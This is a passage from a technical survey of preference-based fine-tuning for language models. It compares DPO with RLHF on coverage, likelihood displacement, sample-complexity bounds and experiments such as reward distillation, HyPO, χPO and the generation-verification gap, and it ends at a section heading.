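(r̂(x, y₁) − r̂(x, y₂) − m)²,

where m is the policy's margin between y₁ and y₂. The pairs need no human labels at this stage, so developers can use many more of them. Fisch and colleagues prove that if the pairs cover all possible responses, and the reference policy gives each a positive probability, the minimiser maximises the regularised objective for r̂.

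That guarantee is useful only to the extent that r̂ is accurate. An unrestricted reward model fitted to one label per pair would have no finite solution either. Distillation can help only because developers can regularise the reward model separately, or because the reward model generalises better from one response to another. To allow for errors in r̂, Fisch and colleagues also propose a pessimistic version that maximises the policy's improvement over the reference policy under the least favourable of several reward models.

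They tested these methods on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries. They relabelled the pairs with a reward model, whose preferences they treated as the truth, then picked 30,000 training pairs so that the longer summary won in a chosen share of them, from 20% to 80%. When that share was 50% or less, every method that used distillation beat both DPO and IPO. This was the harder case, because this reward model tended to favour longer summaries.

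The pessimistic version with five reward models generally did best in that range. But the researchers had trained those five models on data with different length biases, which prepared this version for the bias they then introduced. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, where they added no bias, the gains were small. This version won 49.7% of its direct comparisons with DPO and lost 46.9%.

### Responses that nobody compared

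More labels on the same pairs reduce the noise and make unanimous results rarer, but they give no information about a response that appears in no pair. Take three responses, A, B and C, a reference policy that gives each a probability of one third, and β = 1. Suppose unlimited comparisons of A with B show that A's reward is 1 higher, and nobody has compared C with either. Every policy that makes A 2.72 times as probable as B minimises the population loss. A policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of about 0.69, 0.26 and 0.05 therefore fits the labels as well as one that gives them about 0.07, 0.03 and 0.90. Azar and colleagues give a similar example for IPO.

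Which of these policies training reaches depends on where it starts and how the policy is parameterised. For a tabular policy with a separate logit, or unnormalised log-probability, for each response, gradient descent raises A's logit, lowers B's by the same amount and leaves C's unchanged. Starting from the reference policy, it ends with probabilities of about 0.51, 0.19 and 0.31 for A, B and C. This is π∗ only if C's true reward is exactly halfway between those of A and B.

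One of Azar and colleagues' experiments does not fit this analysis. They report that DPO training reduced to zero the probability of a response that had never won, which should happen if the response has also lost at least once. But the dataset they print for the experiment contains only two comparisons, both between the other two responses and with opposite results. Neither DPO's loss nor IPO's then depends on the third response's logit, so training should not have changed it.

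*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) uses uncompared responses to argue that DPO has a weakness that RLHF lacks. Its Theorem 4.1 states that every policy RLHF can find also minimises DPO's loss on the same dataset, but that RLHF cannot find some of the policies that minimise DPO's loss. The first part follows from the closed form. If a reward minimises the reward model's loss, the best policy for that reward has a DPO loss equal to that minimum, and no policy can have a lower one.

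Xu and colleagues give a counterexample with three responses and one comparison, in which the first response beats the second.

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A minimiser of DPO's loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| RLHF's policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the only comparison in the data prefers y₁ to y₂, and the reference policy gives these two responses equal probability and a third, y₃, zero. If a policy gives y₁ probability a and y₂ probability b, its DPO loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β). This is zero when b = 0, for any positive a, so a policy can minimise the loss while giving the remaining probability to y₃. RLHF cannot give y₃ any probability, because its closed-form solution multiplies the reference policy's probability for y₃, which is zero, by exp(reward/β).

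The methods differ here only because the reference policy gives y₃ zero probability. Suppose instead that it gives y₃ some positive probability, as a language model would. Any DPO policy that gives every response a positive probability then defines a finite reward for each, β log(π/π_ref). A reward model that outputs these rewards fits the comparison equally well, and exact RLHF with that reward model returns the same policy. So if the reward model is unrestricted, RLHF can make any error on y₃ that DPO can.

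Training can approach the counterexample's minimum but never reach it, because the minimum requires b = 0 and a language model's probabilities are never exactly zero. RLHF's policy in the table also requires an infinite reward difference. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, object that a response which always wins must have an unboundedly higher reward under the Bradley-Terry model, and that the construction lets DPO's implicit reward be wrong by an arbitrarily large amount.

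Xu and colleagues support the theorem with a small experiment using eight prompts and eight possible responses. They fixed the best response to each prompt and trained small neural networks on a limited set of comparisons. DPO raised the probability of one response outside the dataset from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also gave high scores to some uncompared responses, but PPO kept their probabilities low. They attribute this to the KL penalty, which PPO applies to responses that the policy generates.

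This shows that DPO can shift probability to uncompared responses in actual training, but not how often it does so in large models. The KL penalty would not protect PPO from every reward model mistake either. At the exact optimum, a response's probability grows in proportion to exp(r̂/β), so the penalty protects PPO only while the mistaken scores are small relative to β.

### When the preferred response becomes less likely

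DPO's loss depends on the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, so it can fall while both responses become less likely, as long as the rejected one's log-probability falls faster. The lost probability goes to other responses. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, define likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses during successful training. It can be harmless if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one.

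When a tabular policy is trained on a single pair, the preferred response cannot lose probability, because no other response's logit rises as much. In a language model it can, because responses share parameters. Razin and colleagues demonstrated this by training models on a single prompt with one-token answers. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens, then trained it with DPO to prefer, for example, "No" over "Never". In OLMo-1B, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs with different prompts, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. In Llama-3-8B, trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but variants such as "yes" gained, which is harmless.

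They explain the result through the vectors that a model uses to represent tokens. A token's logit is the inner product of its vector and a hidden state that represents the text so far. Training on a pair moves the hidden state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. This raises the logit of any token whose vector points in that direction.

A one-dimensional example shows how the opposite answer can benefit. "Never" is at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1, so the direction from "Never" to "No" is positive. A step of size 1 in that direction changes the three logits by −2, −1 and +1, so "No" gains on "Never" while "Yes" gains on both.

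For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. They sum the model's hidden states over the tokens of each response, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the preferred response's sum. A higher score should mean more displacement. To test this, they trained models on groups of 512 pairs from the UltraFeedback preference dataset, with scores that differed between groups. The log-probability of the preferred responses fell further in groups with higher scores and rose in groups with low scores. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the effect.

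In one experiment, displacement made models refuse fewer unsafe requests, even though they were being trained to refuse them. Each model generated two responses to every prompt, and an automatic judge favoured refusals. For more than 70% of prompts, both responses were refusals. DPO reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores increased refusals instead. Adding a term that rewards imitation of the preferred responses also increased them, but by less.

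The dataset provided little direct evidence that refusing is better than complying, because most pairs compared one refusal with another. The experiment did not include RLHF, so it doesn't show whether a reward model trained on the same pairs would have avoided the problem.

A falling probability for both responses can also be correct. If the best response is missing from the dataset, π∗ may move probability away from every response that people compared. Song and colleagues illustrate this with three responses whose rewards depend linearly on two features. The second response's features lie halfway between those of the first and third. The printed reward weights would make the third response the worst. Reversing them gives rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10, which is evidently the intended example.

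Comparisons between the first two responses show that the second has a reward 4.5 higher than the first. By linearity, the third has a reward 4.5 higher than the second. With β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, π∗ gives the third response 98.9% of the time, while the probability of the second falls from 33% to 1.1%. DPO can find this policy even if no comparison includes the third response.

Song and colleagues also simulated 100 responses with 16 features each and generated 10,000 preference labels for pairs among the first 50, which did not include the best response. Both DPO and reinforcement learning with a learned reward made the best response more likely and the preferred responses less likely. When the researchers removed the shared features, DPO still raised the average probability of uncompared responses, although the data then contained no information about their quality. A rise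 in the probability of uncompared responses can therefore be good generalisation or an accident, and DPO's loss does not distinguish between the two.

### How much coverage each method needs

Song and colleagues express the problem of uncompared responses as conditions on coverage. They assume that the reference policy generates the compared responses, and measure coverage by the ratio π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x). Global coverage means that a constant C bounds this ratio for every prompt, response and policy that training might produce. Local coverage requires a bound only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy.

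They then assume that DPO's implicit reward is accurate on responses like those in its data. Specifically, its mean squared error over responses from the reference policy is at most ε, after correcting for a constant that depends on the prompt. Under global coverage, they prove that the regularised suboptimality gap is at most a constant times C√ε. If global coverage fails, some policy is equally accurate on the data but has a regularised value of minus infinity.

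Their counterexample uses a reference policy that produces only y₁ and y₂, never y₃. Suppose the implicit rewards of y₁ and y₂ are both too low by √ε. Their probabilities are then e^(−√ε/β) times those under π∗, and the remaining probability goes to y₃. With √ε = 0.01 and β = 0.1, y₃ receives 9.5%. The KL divergence from the reference policy is therefore infinite, even though both rewards are wrong by only 0.01. Unlike Xu and colleagues' example, this one works without unbounded true rewards or large errors on the compared responses.

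For RLHF, Song and colleagues prove that local coverage is enough. If the reward model's scores always lie between −R′ and R′, the KL divergence of RLHF's policy is at most 2R′/β. The regularised gap is then at most proportional to √ε times the constant for policies within that distance. The limit on scores is essential because, as they acknowledge, RLHF would fail in the same way as DPO if a reward model could give y₃ an unlimited score. They defend the assumption by arguing that developers routinely clip or normalise rewards, while DPO has no natural equivalent.

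The counterexample again relies on a response that the reference policy can never give. With a language model, C is finite but may be very large. Suppose the reference policy gives each token of a 20-token response a probability of 0.1. The whole response then has a probability of 10^−20. If the policy class includes a policy that always gives this response, C is at least 10^20, which makes the guarantee useless for any realistic ε.

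Limiting the scores prevents such extreme ratios. Exact RLHF can increase a response's probability by at most a factor of e^(2R′/β), however long the response is. With R′ = 1, this factor is 7.4 for β = 1 but about 490 million for β = 0.1. RLHF therefore has a real theoretical advantage, but at small β its worst-case guarantee may also be too weak to be useful.

Song and colleagues' hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO) trains on the labelled pairs with DPO's loss and adds a penalty that DPO lacks, on the current policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. It computes this penalty using new responses sampled from the current policy. These responses need no labels, so HyPO requires neither a reward model nor a value function, but it does require generating text during training.

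Song and colleagues compared HyPO with DPO on TL;DR summaries, using GPT-4 as the judge. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO had a win rate of 50.5% and a KL divergence of 49, while DPO had a win rate of 44.4% and a KL divergence of 69. With a model half the size, the win rates were 46.4% for HyPO and 42.2% for DPO. The gain was smaller when they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, where HyPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 30.7% on AlpacaEval 2 and DPO had 28.4%. These results support the idea that DPO controls KL divergence too weakly, but they do not establish that poor coverage caused all of DPO's shortfall. Song and colleagues also note that HyPO still did worse on the summaries than published results for PPO.

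### A stronger penalty than KL

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is part of the problem in both RLHF and DPO. Suppose training raises a response's probability from one in a million to 0.1. This adds only 0.1 × log(100,000), or about 1.2, to the KL divergence. Yet the data contain almost no information about that response, so its estimated reward may be badly wrong.

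One proposed remedy is to penalise the χ² (chi-squared) divergence in addition to the KL divergence. The χ² divergence depends on the average of π/π_ref over responses drawn from π. Raising a response's probability from one in a million under π_ref to 0.1 under π adds about 0.1 × 100,000, or 10,000, to that average. The penalty therefore discourages large increases in the probability of responses that the data cover poorly.

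The resulting method, χ²-preference optimisation (χPO), changes one line of DPO, replacing the implicit reward β log z, where z = π/π_ref, with β(z + log z). This expression comes from adding the new penalty to the regularised objective and solving for the reward, which also gives a constant for each prompt. The constant cancels between two responses, as β log Z(x) does in DPO, so developers can train on the same pairs without a reward model. The added z limits how far a large reward can move the policy. The value of log z reaches 10 when z is about 22,000, but z + log z reaches 10 when z is about 7.9.

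Huang and colleagues' guarantee compares χPO with any other policy on the true reward, without any penalty. The other policy's coverage coefficient is the average of π/π_ref over its own responses. If it always gives one response, to which the reference policy gives probability q, the coefficient is 1/q. The number of comparisons χPO needs to earn nearly as much reward as that policy grows with this coefficient alone. For methods without pessimism, it typically grows with the largest coefficient of any policy in the class, so a single poorly covered policy can make the guarantee useless even if nobody would want to use that policy.

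The result assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, bounded rewards and a policy class that contains the optimum of the new objective, which differs from π∗ because the penalty is different. Huang and colleagues also define DPO to exclude policies that give probability to responses the reference policy never gives, which rules out Xu and colleagues' counterexample. Huang and colleagues' criticism of DPO still applies without these zero-probability responses, because a response with a very small probability can cause the same problem.

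Huang and colleagues also examined a simpler remedy, adding a term to DPO's loss that rewards the policy for imitating the reference policy's responses. Other researchers had proved a similar guarantee for this method, but only for policy classes that satisfy a convexity condition, which large language models do not meet. Huang and colleagues prove that the guarantee can fail without that condition. Razin and colleagues found that an imitation term stopped refusal rates from falling, which is consistent with this proof because a method can work on one dataset without a guarantee for all of them.

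Pessimism cannot add information that is missing from the comparisons. If the reference policy gives an excellent response only once in a million samples, a policy that always gives it has a coverage coefficient of a million. χPO is then guaranteed a similar reward only with a correspondingly large number of comparisons.

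## How many comparisons DPO and reward modelling need

DPO and RLHF learn from the same labels through the same logistic loss, so if one needs fewer labels, the reason must be the kind of model it trains. RLHF trains a reward model, which scores finished responses, while DPO directly trains a policy, which assigns a probability to every possible next token. Researchers compare the two methods by proving bounds on the suboptimality gap that remains after n comparisons. A gap proportional to 1/√n halves when n quadruples, and a gap proportional to 1/n halves when n doubles.

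### Linear rewards and log-linear policies

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, derived bounds for both methods in a simplified setting. They describe each response by numerical features and assume that its true reward is a weighted sum of d_R features and lies between 0 and 1. Their policies are log-linear, meaning the probability of a response is proportional to exp(θ · ψ(x, y)), where ψ(x, y) is a list of d_P features and θ holds the weights that training adjusts. They assume that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the policy class contains both π∗ and the reference policy, and that optimisation is exact, although they also analyse gradient descent.

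They measure how far the learned policy's true reward, without any penalty, falls short of the highest attainable. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the gap is

- √(d_R/n) plus a regularisation term for RLHF
- d_P/(βn) plus a regularisation term for DPO.

Here n is the number of labelled pairs, and d_R and d_P are the numbers of weights in the reward model and the policy. The first term in each line is statistical error, which shrinks as n grows. The regularisation term arises because both methods estimate π∗, whose reward is below the maximum because the KL penalty keeps it near the reference policy. This term is at most β times the KL divergence of the reward-maximising policy from the reference policy. If the reference policy gives the best response 1% of the time and β = 0.1, this bound is 0.46, however large the dataset.

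Suppose the reward model and the policy both have d weights. The statistical terms are equal when √(d/n) = d/(βn), which gives n = d/β². With β = 0.1, this is 100d. The table shows both terms for d = 1,000 and β = 0.1.

| Comparisons n | RLHF: √(d/n) | DPO: d/(βn) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.32 | 1.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Ten times as many comparisons divide the statistical term in DPO's bound by 10, but RLHF's by only 3.2. But DPO's term grows in proportion to the number of weights, not its square root, and a small β makes it larger. If the policy needs ten times as many weights as the reward model, the two terms become equal at 10,000 comparisons per reward weight instead of 100.

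Nika and colleagues conclude that RLHF has the smaller gap when n is less than d, which they consider usual for large language models. But rewards in their setting lie between 0 and 1, so the gap can never exceed 1. When n is less than d, both statistical terms are above 1, so neither bound limits the gap any further. RLHF's bound becomes informative at about n = d and DPO's at about n = d/β.

The crossing at 100d is only a rough guide, because these figures ignore constants that can be large. RLHF's full bound contains a factor that grows with the largest possible reward difference, because a comparison is less informative when one response nearly always wins. If the reward weights form a vector of length at most 1, this factor is about 9.5. Both bounds also grow when the compared responses hardly differ in some feature.

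A developer can also choose β to suit the amount of data. Setting β = √(d_P/n) makes DPO's statistical term √(d_P/n), which has the same form as RLHF's, and the regularisation term shrinks as n grows. Nika and colleagues note that setting β to zero would remove the regularisation term from RLHF's bound but make DPO's bound infinite. In practice, a β of zero would also remove RLHF's protection against mistakes in the reward model.

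### RLHF's rate under a KL penalty

The 1/√n rate for RLHF comes from an analysis that takes the policy's value to fall in proportion to the reward model's error. After n comparisons, the model's average squared error is of order d/n, so a typical error, and with it the gap, is of order √(d/n). Near the regularised optimum, however, a small error lowers the policy's value by much less. The previous section showed for two responses that an error e lowers it by an amount proportional to e²/β. If e² is of order d/n, the gap is of order d/(βn), which is the form of DPO's bound.

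Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, proved a general version of this. If a policy is the exact optimum for a learned reward, its regularised gap is at most 1/β times the average squared error of that reward. The average is over responses from a policy that is optimal for some mixture of the true and learned rewards. Earlier analyses bounded the gap with the error itself rather than its square, which discarded the benefit of the KL penalty.

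They also proved a lower limit. For any method, there are problems that require a number of comparisons of at least the order of

the smaller of d/(βε) and d/ε²

to reach a regularised gap of ε. (Their formula has the logarithm of the size of the reward class in place of d, and for linear rewards this is roughly proportional to d.) The first expression is smaller when ε is below β. In terms of n, the gap can fall like √(d/n) until it reaches β, and like d/(βn) after that. The change happens at n = d/β², exactly where Nika and colleagues' two bounds cross. Their rate for RLHF is therefore reasonable up to that point and too pessimistic beyond it.

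A more direct argument also shows that the crossing comes from a difference between the two proofs, not the two methods. If the reward model and the policy use the same features, DPO's implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), is a weighted sum of those features plus a constant for each prompt, just like the reward model's score. Both methods then fit the same function to the same labels. Unless a limit on the size of the weights interferes, exact RLHF returns the policy that DPO finds, and any bound for one method holds for the other. Shi and colleagues likewise find no difference in the number of samples needed when rewards are linear and the policy has matching features. Nika and colleagues present √(d_R/n) as both an upper and a lower bound on RLHF's error, but with shared features the lower bound cannot hold once n is well above d/β².

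Zhao, Ye and colleagues' guarantee does require more than ordinary RLHF provides. Their method collects human labels in two rounds:

1. The reference policy generates pairs, people label them, and developers fit a reward model.
2. The best policy for that reward model generates new pairs, people label these too, and developers refit the reward model to all the data.

The first round has to make the reward accurate to within about β on every response. The number of comparisons this takes depends on how well the reference policy covers the possible responses, but not on ε. The second round needs a number of comparisons proportional to 1/(βε). Poor coverage therefore adds a fixed number of comparisons instead of multiplying the total. Both counts also contain a factor of e^B, where B is the largest possible reward. This factor is about 2.7 when B = 1 and 148 when B = 5.

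The 1/n rate is also possible with a fixed dataset. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) shows this for a method that lowers each response's estimated reward by an allowance for uncertainty, which is largest where the data are thin, and then finds the regularised optimum for the reduced rewards. The main analysis uses noisy numerical ratings, and the paper extends it to Bradley-Terry comparisons. The data need to cover only the responses that π∗ gives, not those of every possible policy.

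They also prove that this coverage is necessary, since in some problems the required number of samples grows in proportion to the largest value of π∗/π_ref. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) also treats coverage of π∗ as necessary and sufficient. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the ratio π∗/π_ref can be as high as about 22,000, so a 1/n rate does not by itself mean that a small dataset is enough.

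For penalties that curve more strongly than KL, such as the χ² divergence, Zhao, Ji and colleagues obtain the 1/n rate without any coverage condition. They measure the gap from the best value of the penalised objective. That objective already penalises poorly covered responses heavily, so a policy can come close to the best value without finding an excellent response that is missing from the data. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) obtains the same rate when the two policies in the KL penalty are swapped, although DPO does not use that penalty.

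These fast rates concern the regularised value. Zhao, Ji and colleagues point out that if the goal is the highest reward without a penalty, the number of samples needed to come within ε of it generally grows at least as fast as 1/ε², so no method can guarantee better than a 1/√n rate. For either value, DPO and RLHF do not inherently differ in the power of n, but a difference can arise if the best policy takes more parameters to describe than the reward does.

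### Why a policy can be harder to describe than a reward

Nika and colleagues expect the reward and the policy to have similar dimensions when each response is a single choice, but suggest that the reward may be much simpler than the policy when a response is a sequence of choices. A language model makes one choice per token, and its choice of the first token has to account for everything that might follow.

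Suppose β = 1 and each response consists of two tokens, with the reference policy choosing each token from two equally likely options. If the first token is A, the two responses have rewards of 0 and 2. If it is B, both responses have a reward of 1. Under the regularised objective, the value of a first token is β times the logarithm of the average of exp(reward/β) over the reference policy's continuations. This value is 1.43 for A and 1 for B, so π∗ starts with A 61% of the time.

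A reward model only has to learn the scores of the four finished responses. The policy must also learn the correct first-token probability, which depends on the later rewards and the reference policy. Shi and colleagues argue that a simple reward can therefore have a complicated best policy.

They prove it with a task in which the policy writes two tokens, a and b. Each first token has d features, and each method has one weight per feature. The reward for the first token is sparse, meaning that only k of its d weights are nonzero, where k is much smaller than d. A second part of the reward depends on both tokens, and Shi and colleagues give both methods the correct weights for this part.

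The difficulty for DPO comes from the second token's features, which include a term that depends on all d features of a and is the same for every b. The reward model accounts for this term automatically because it already has the right weight for it. In the policy, the term cancels when the second-token probabilities are normalised, so the policy can express it only by changing the probability of the first token. All d of the policy's first-token weights may then be nonzero, even though the corresponding reward weights are sparse.

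Shi and colleagues measure error as the average squared difference between estimated and true reward differences on the compared pairs. With n pairs, they prove that

- reward learning can achieve an error of order √(k log d/n)
- DPO's error is at least of order d/n.

With d = 10,000 features, k = 10 relevant ones and n = 20,000 pairs, the reward model's error is about 0.07 and DPO's is about 0.5, ignoring constants. DPO's error expression falls faster as n increases. The two are equal when n = d²/(k log d), or about 1.1 million pairs, and DPO's is smaller for larger n.

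With more than 1.1 million pairs, the theorem's lower bound on DPO's error is below its upper bound on the reward model's error, so the theorem no longer separates the methods. This reversal does not prove that DPO does better. Another result in the same paper gives an upper bound of order d/n on the error of reward learning with ordinary maximum likelihood. A developer with plenty of data could use that method instead.

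### What the advantage depends on

In this example, the reward model's advantage at small n depends on a training procedure that favours sparse rewards. To reach the second ceiling, √(k log d/n), Shi and colleagues add an ℓ1 penalty to the reward model's loss. The penalty is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the model's weights, and it pushes weights towards zero unless the data clearly support them. Without it, their ceiling for the reward model is of the same order as DPO's floor.

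The lower bound on DPO's error also has a limitation. Its proof allows the policy's first-token weights to be any vector up to a certain length, as if nothing were known about them in advance. But in this task a developer could calculate the dense part from the features, the reference policy and the second-token weights that both methods receive. The policy's weights differ from the calculated ones in only k places, so applying the ℓ1 penalty to that difference would give DPO the same error of order √(k log d/n), by the lemma that Shi and colleagues use for the reward model. Ordinary DPO does not do this, and with a real language model, calculating the value of all possible continuations would take far too much computation. The theorem therefore identifies a plausible weakness of DPO, but not a limit that applies to every method that learns a policy directly.

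The difference is also less clear when measured by the value of the resulting policies. For the regularised suboptimality gap, Shi and colleagues prove an upper bound for RLHF of order (k log d/n)^(1/4) and a lower bound for DPO of order d/n, each multiplied by a factor that depends on the data. Without these factors, the bounds in the example are 0.26 for RLHF and 0.5 for DPO, and they cross at about 48,000 pairs instead of 1.1 million. The fourth root probably makes RLHF look worse than it is, because the proof bounds the gap by the size of the reward error, as the older analyses did. With enough coverage, Zhao, Ye and colleagues' argument would replace the fourth root with a square root.

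### A test with 1,000 to 9,000 pairs

Shi and colleagues tested the prediction on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), after fine-tuning it on 5,000 question-and-answer examples. They drew training sets of 1,000 to 9,000 pairs from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, which labels both the better response and the safer one in each pair. For each kind of label, they trained one copy of the model with DPO and another as a reward model. They compared the reward model's scores with the DPO policy's implicit rewards, repeating the experiment with three random seeds.

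Reward learning did better than DPO as the number of pairs fell, for both kinds of label. Every model reached at least 85% accuracy on its training data, so DPO's weaker results are not simply due to a failure to fit the labels. One would expect this pattern if DPO needs more comparisons to learn an equally good reward.

The experiment is weaker evidence for the sparsity explanation. Shi and colleagues mention no ℓ1 penalty when describing the training, and nobody knows whether the rewards behind these labels are sparse. The reward model also has a different output layer from the policy, which may affect how well it learns for reasons unrelated to sparsity. They did not tune the training settings extensively, and the range of 1,000 to 9,000 pairs is too narrow to show whether DPO would eventually catch up. The experiment measures the quality of the learned rewards, so it does not show how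 much better a policy trained on the reward model would be.

### Why a reward model cannot add information

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask why RLHF often does better than DPO in experiments when learning a reward first seems unnecessary. They prove that under certain conditions this extra step makes no difference.

Suppose the reward model can represent exactly the rewards that policies in the policy class define. Choosing the reward that makes the labels most probable is then the same problem as choosing the policy whose implicit reward does so, because maximum likelihood gives the same answer however the candidates are parameterised. When RLHF converts its learned reward into the best policy for that reward, it therefore arrives at the policy that DPO found directly.

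This equivalence requires exact optimisation, but not unlimited data or good coverage. Swamy and colleagues first prove it without a reference policy. When they add a reference policy, they also assume that the policy class contains the policy DPO would choose from all possible policies.

Their second argument uses the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. It implies that fitting a reward model to the preference pairs can lose information about people's preferences but cannot add any. Scoring new responses with the reward model adds no new human judgements.

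However, the inequality limits only how much information is available, not how easily a training procedure can use it. A telephone directory sorted by number contains the same information as one sorted by name, but finding a person in it takes much longer. Similarly, a reward model might make it easier to find a good policy from limited data.

Swamy and colleagues' explanation is that for many tasks the reward is simpler than the best policy, and that neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples. They call the difference in complexity a generation-verification gap, since the policy has to generate a good response while the reward model only has to recognise one. In their maze example, judging a route only requires checking that it reaches the exit without passing through a wall, while producing one requires choosing the right direction at every point.

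If this is correct, the first stage of RLHF selects a simple reward, and the second stage finds the best policy for it. RLHF effectively searches only the policies that are optimal for simple rewards, whereas DPO searches all the policies in its class. Swamy and colleagues prove that, in this case, RLHF finds the policy optimal for a simple reward that makes the labels most probable, provided the second stage can reach the exact optimum for the learned reward.

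Swamy and colleagues' explanation assumes that neural networks tend to learn simpler functions, a tendency that other researchers have observed and explained in several ways. The explanation depends on this assumption because, when the reward and policy classes have the same size, counting the possible rewards and policies gives neither method an advantage. In Shi and colleagues' task, the ℓ1 penalty explicitly favours simple rewards.

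### Testing the rival explanations

To test the idea, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia language models to write summaries, using human preferences from the TL;DR dataset. To remove other differences between the methods, they started the reward model and the policy from the same fine-tuned model and trained both on the same pairs. They also used DPO to train the policy in both cases, so that neither method benefited from a better optimiser.

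In the version with a reward model, the current policy generated 25 summaries for each prompt. The reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy to prefer the highest-ranked summary to the lowest-ranked one. With GPT-4o as the judge, this method did clearly better than ordinary DPO on the original pairs with the same number of training steps. It also improved policies already trained with DPO, using no new human labels, and did better than a second pass of ordinary DPO.

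Swamy and colleagues considered several other explanations for this result. One is that extra samples make optimisation easier even if they contain no new information, just as extra filled-in squares can make a Sudoku easier. To test this, they nearly tripled the number of prompts for which the policy generated summaries. The win rate hardly changed, which suggests that extra samples of this kind were not the main source of the improvement.

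Poor control of the KL divergence is another possible explanation for the gap. Song and colleagues reduced this problem by adding a KL penalty to DPO, but Swamy and colleagues note that such a penalty does not close the whole gap. In their own experiment, they used the same form of regularisation in both versions and still found a difference.

The original pairs contained summaries from many models, and reward models might also make better use of such varied data. To check this, they built a narrower dataset in which a single fine-tuned model wrote all the summaries and GPT-4o chose the winners. Training with a reward model still improved a policy already trained with DPO. But both versions performed about equally well when they started from the fine-tuned model.

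The second result fits Swamy and colleagues' explanation less well. Using a single model for the summaries does not make the reward more complicated, so learning it first should still have helped. But ordinary DPO now also trained on summaries from the policy's starting point, so part of the advantage in the main experiment may come from the source of the compared responses. The reward model's pairs were also the best and worst of 25 summaries, which probably gave a clearer contrast than most of the original pairs.

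Another possibility is that reward models are better at judging unfamiliar responses, but Swamy and colleagues found a difference even on familiar ones. On held-out pairs from the same source as the training data, an ordinary reward model predicted preferences best. A model that scored each summary by its log-probability did worse, and DPO's implicit reward did worse still. This is what one would expect if a policy is harder to learn than a reward model from the same pairs, though it does not rule out a further difference on unfamiliar responses.

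They also found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries nearly as well as one the same size as the policy. Reward models much larger than the policy brought no clear improvement. This suggests that judging summaries is probably simpler than writing them, at least for the models in this experiment.

Their explanation predicts that the advantage should disappear when the reward is no simpler than the policy. They tested this in two ways:

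- **Two-word summaries.** With so few tokens to choose, the policy has little planning to do and is not much harder to learn than the reward. Adding a reward model to DPO improved the win rate by only about 1 percentage point.
- **A more complicated reward.** They replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a score based on how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with one written by a person. To calculate it, a reward model would need to know the human summary for every prompt. Training with the reward model brought no improvement.

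Both results match the prediction, but they have other possible explanations. Two-word summaries may leave less room for any method to improve on DPO. With ROUGE-L, a reward model has no access to the human summary for a new prompt, so its scores may have been too inaccurate to help. An extra pass of ordinary DPO did raise the ROUGE-L score slightly, so there was still some room for improvement.

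Finally, Swamy and colleagues trained both versions on progressively smaller parts of the dataset. The advantage of learning the reward first stayed at roughly 10 to 12 percentage points throughout. If that advantage came from saving data, one might expect it to be largest with the fewest pairs and to shrink as pairs accumulate. They argue that more data may allow the reward model to learn a more complicated reward that is still simpler than its best policy, and that the advantage would disappear only with far more data than they had. That is possible, so the experiment cannot show whether the advantage comes from a shortage of comparisons or from a lasting difference in how the two versions train.

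## When the policy class or the preference model does not fit

The guarantee requires that the policy class contain π∗ and that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model for some reward. If either condition fails, DPO and RLHF can still differ, however many comparisons people make. If the policy class lacks π∗, more labels determine DPO's solution more precisely, but it is still the wrong policy. If no reward explains people's choices, π∗ does not exist.

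### DPO as a projection

A language model cannot set every response's probability separately, so training can produce only a limited set of implicit rewards. If none of them reproduces the differences in r∗, no policy in the class predicts people's choices correctly on every pair. Collecting more labels improves the estimates of the true win rates but does not enlarge the class.

In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee work out what DPO does in this situation. With unlimited data, it minimises

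Σ n(y₁, y₂) · KL(p∗ ‖ p),

where the sum runs over pairs of responses and n(y₁, y₂) is the number of comparisons of each pair. The true probability that y₁ wins is p∗, and p is the probability that the policy's implicit reward predicts. DPO therefore projects the true reward onto the set of available implicit rewards, by picking the one whose predictions are closest to the truth on average. When the set contains r∗, the distance is zero and the weights n make no difference. Otherwise the policy has to accept errors on some pairs to reduce errors on others, and the weights settle which. Ten times as many labels in the same proportions would give the same answer.

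With an accurate reward model, the second stage of RLHF instead finds the policy in the class with the smallest KL(π ‖ π∗), because a policy's regularised value falls short of that of π∗ by β · KL(π ‖ π∗). This divergence depends on the policy's own responses, not on the mix of comparisons in the dataset.

### A policy with one parameter

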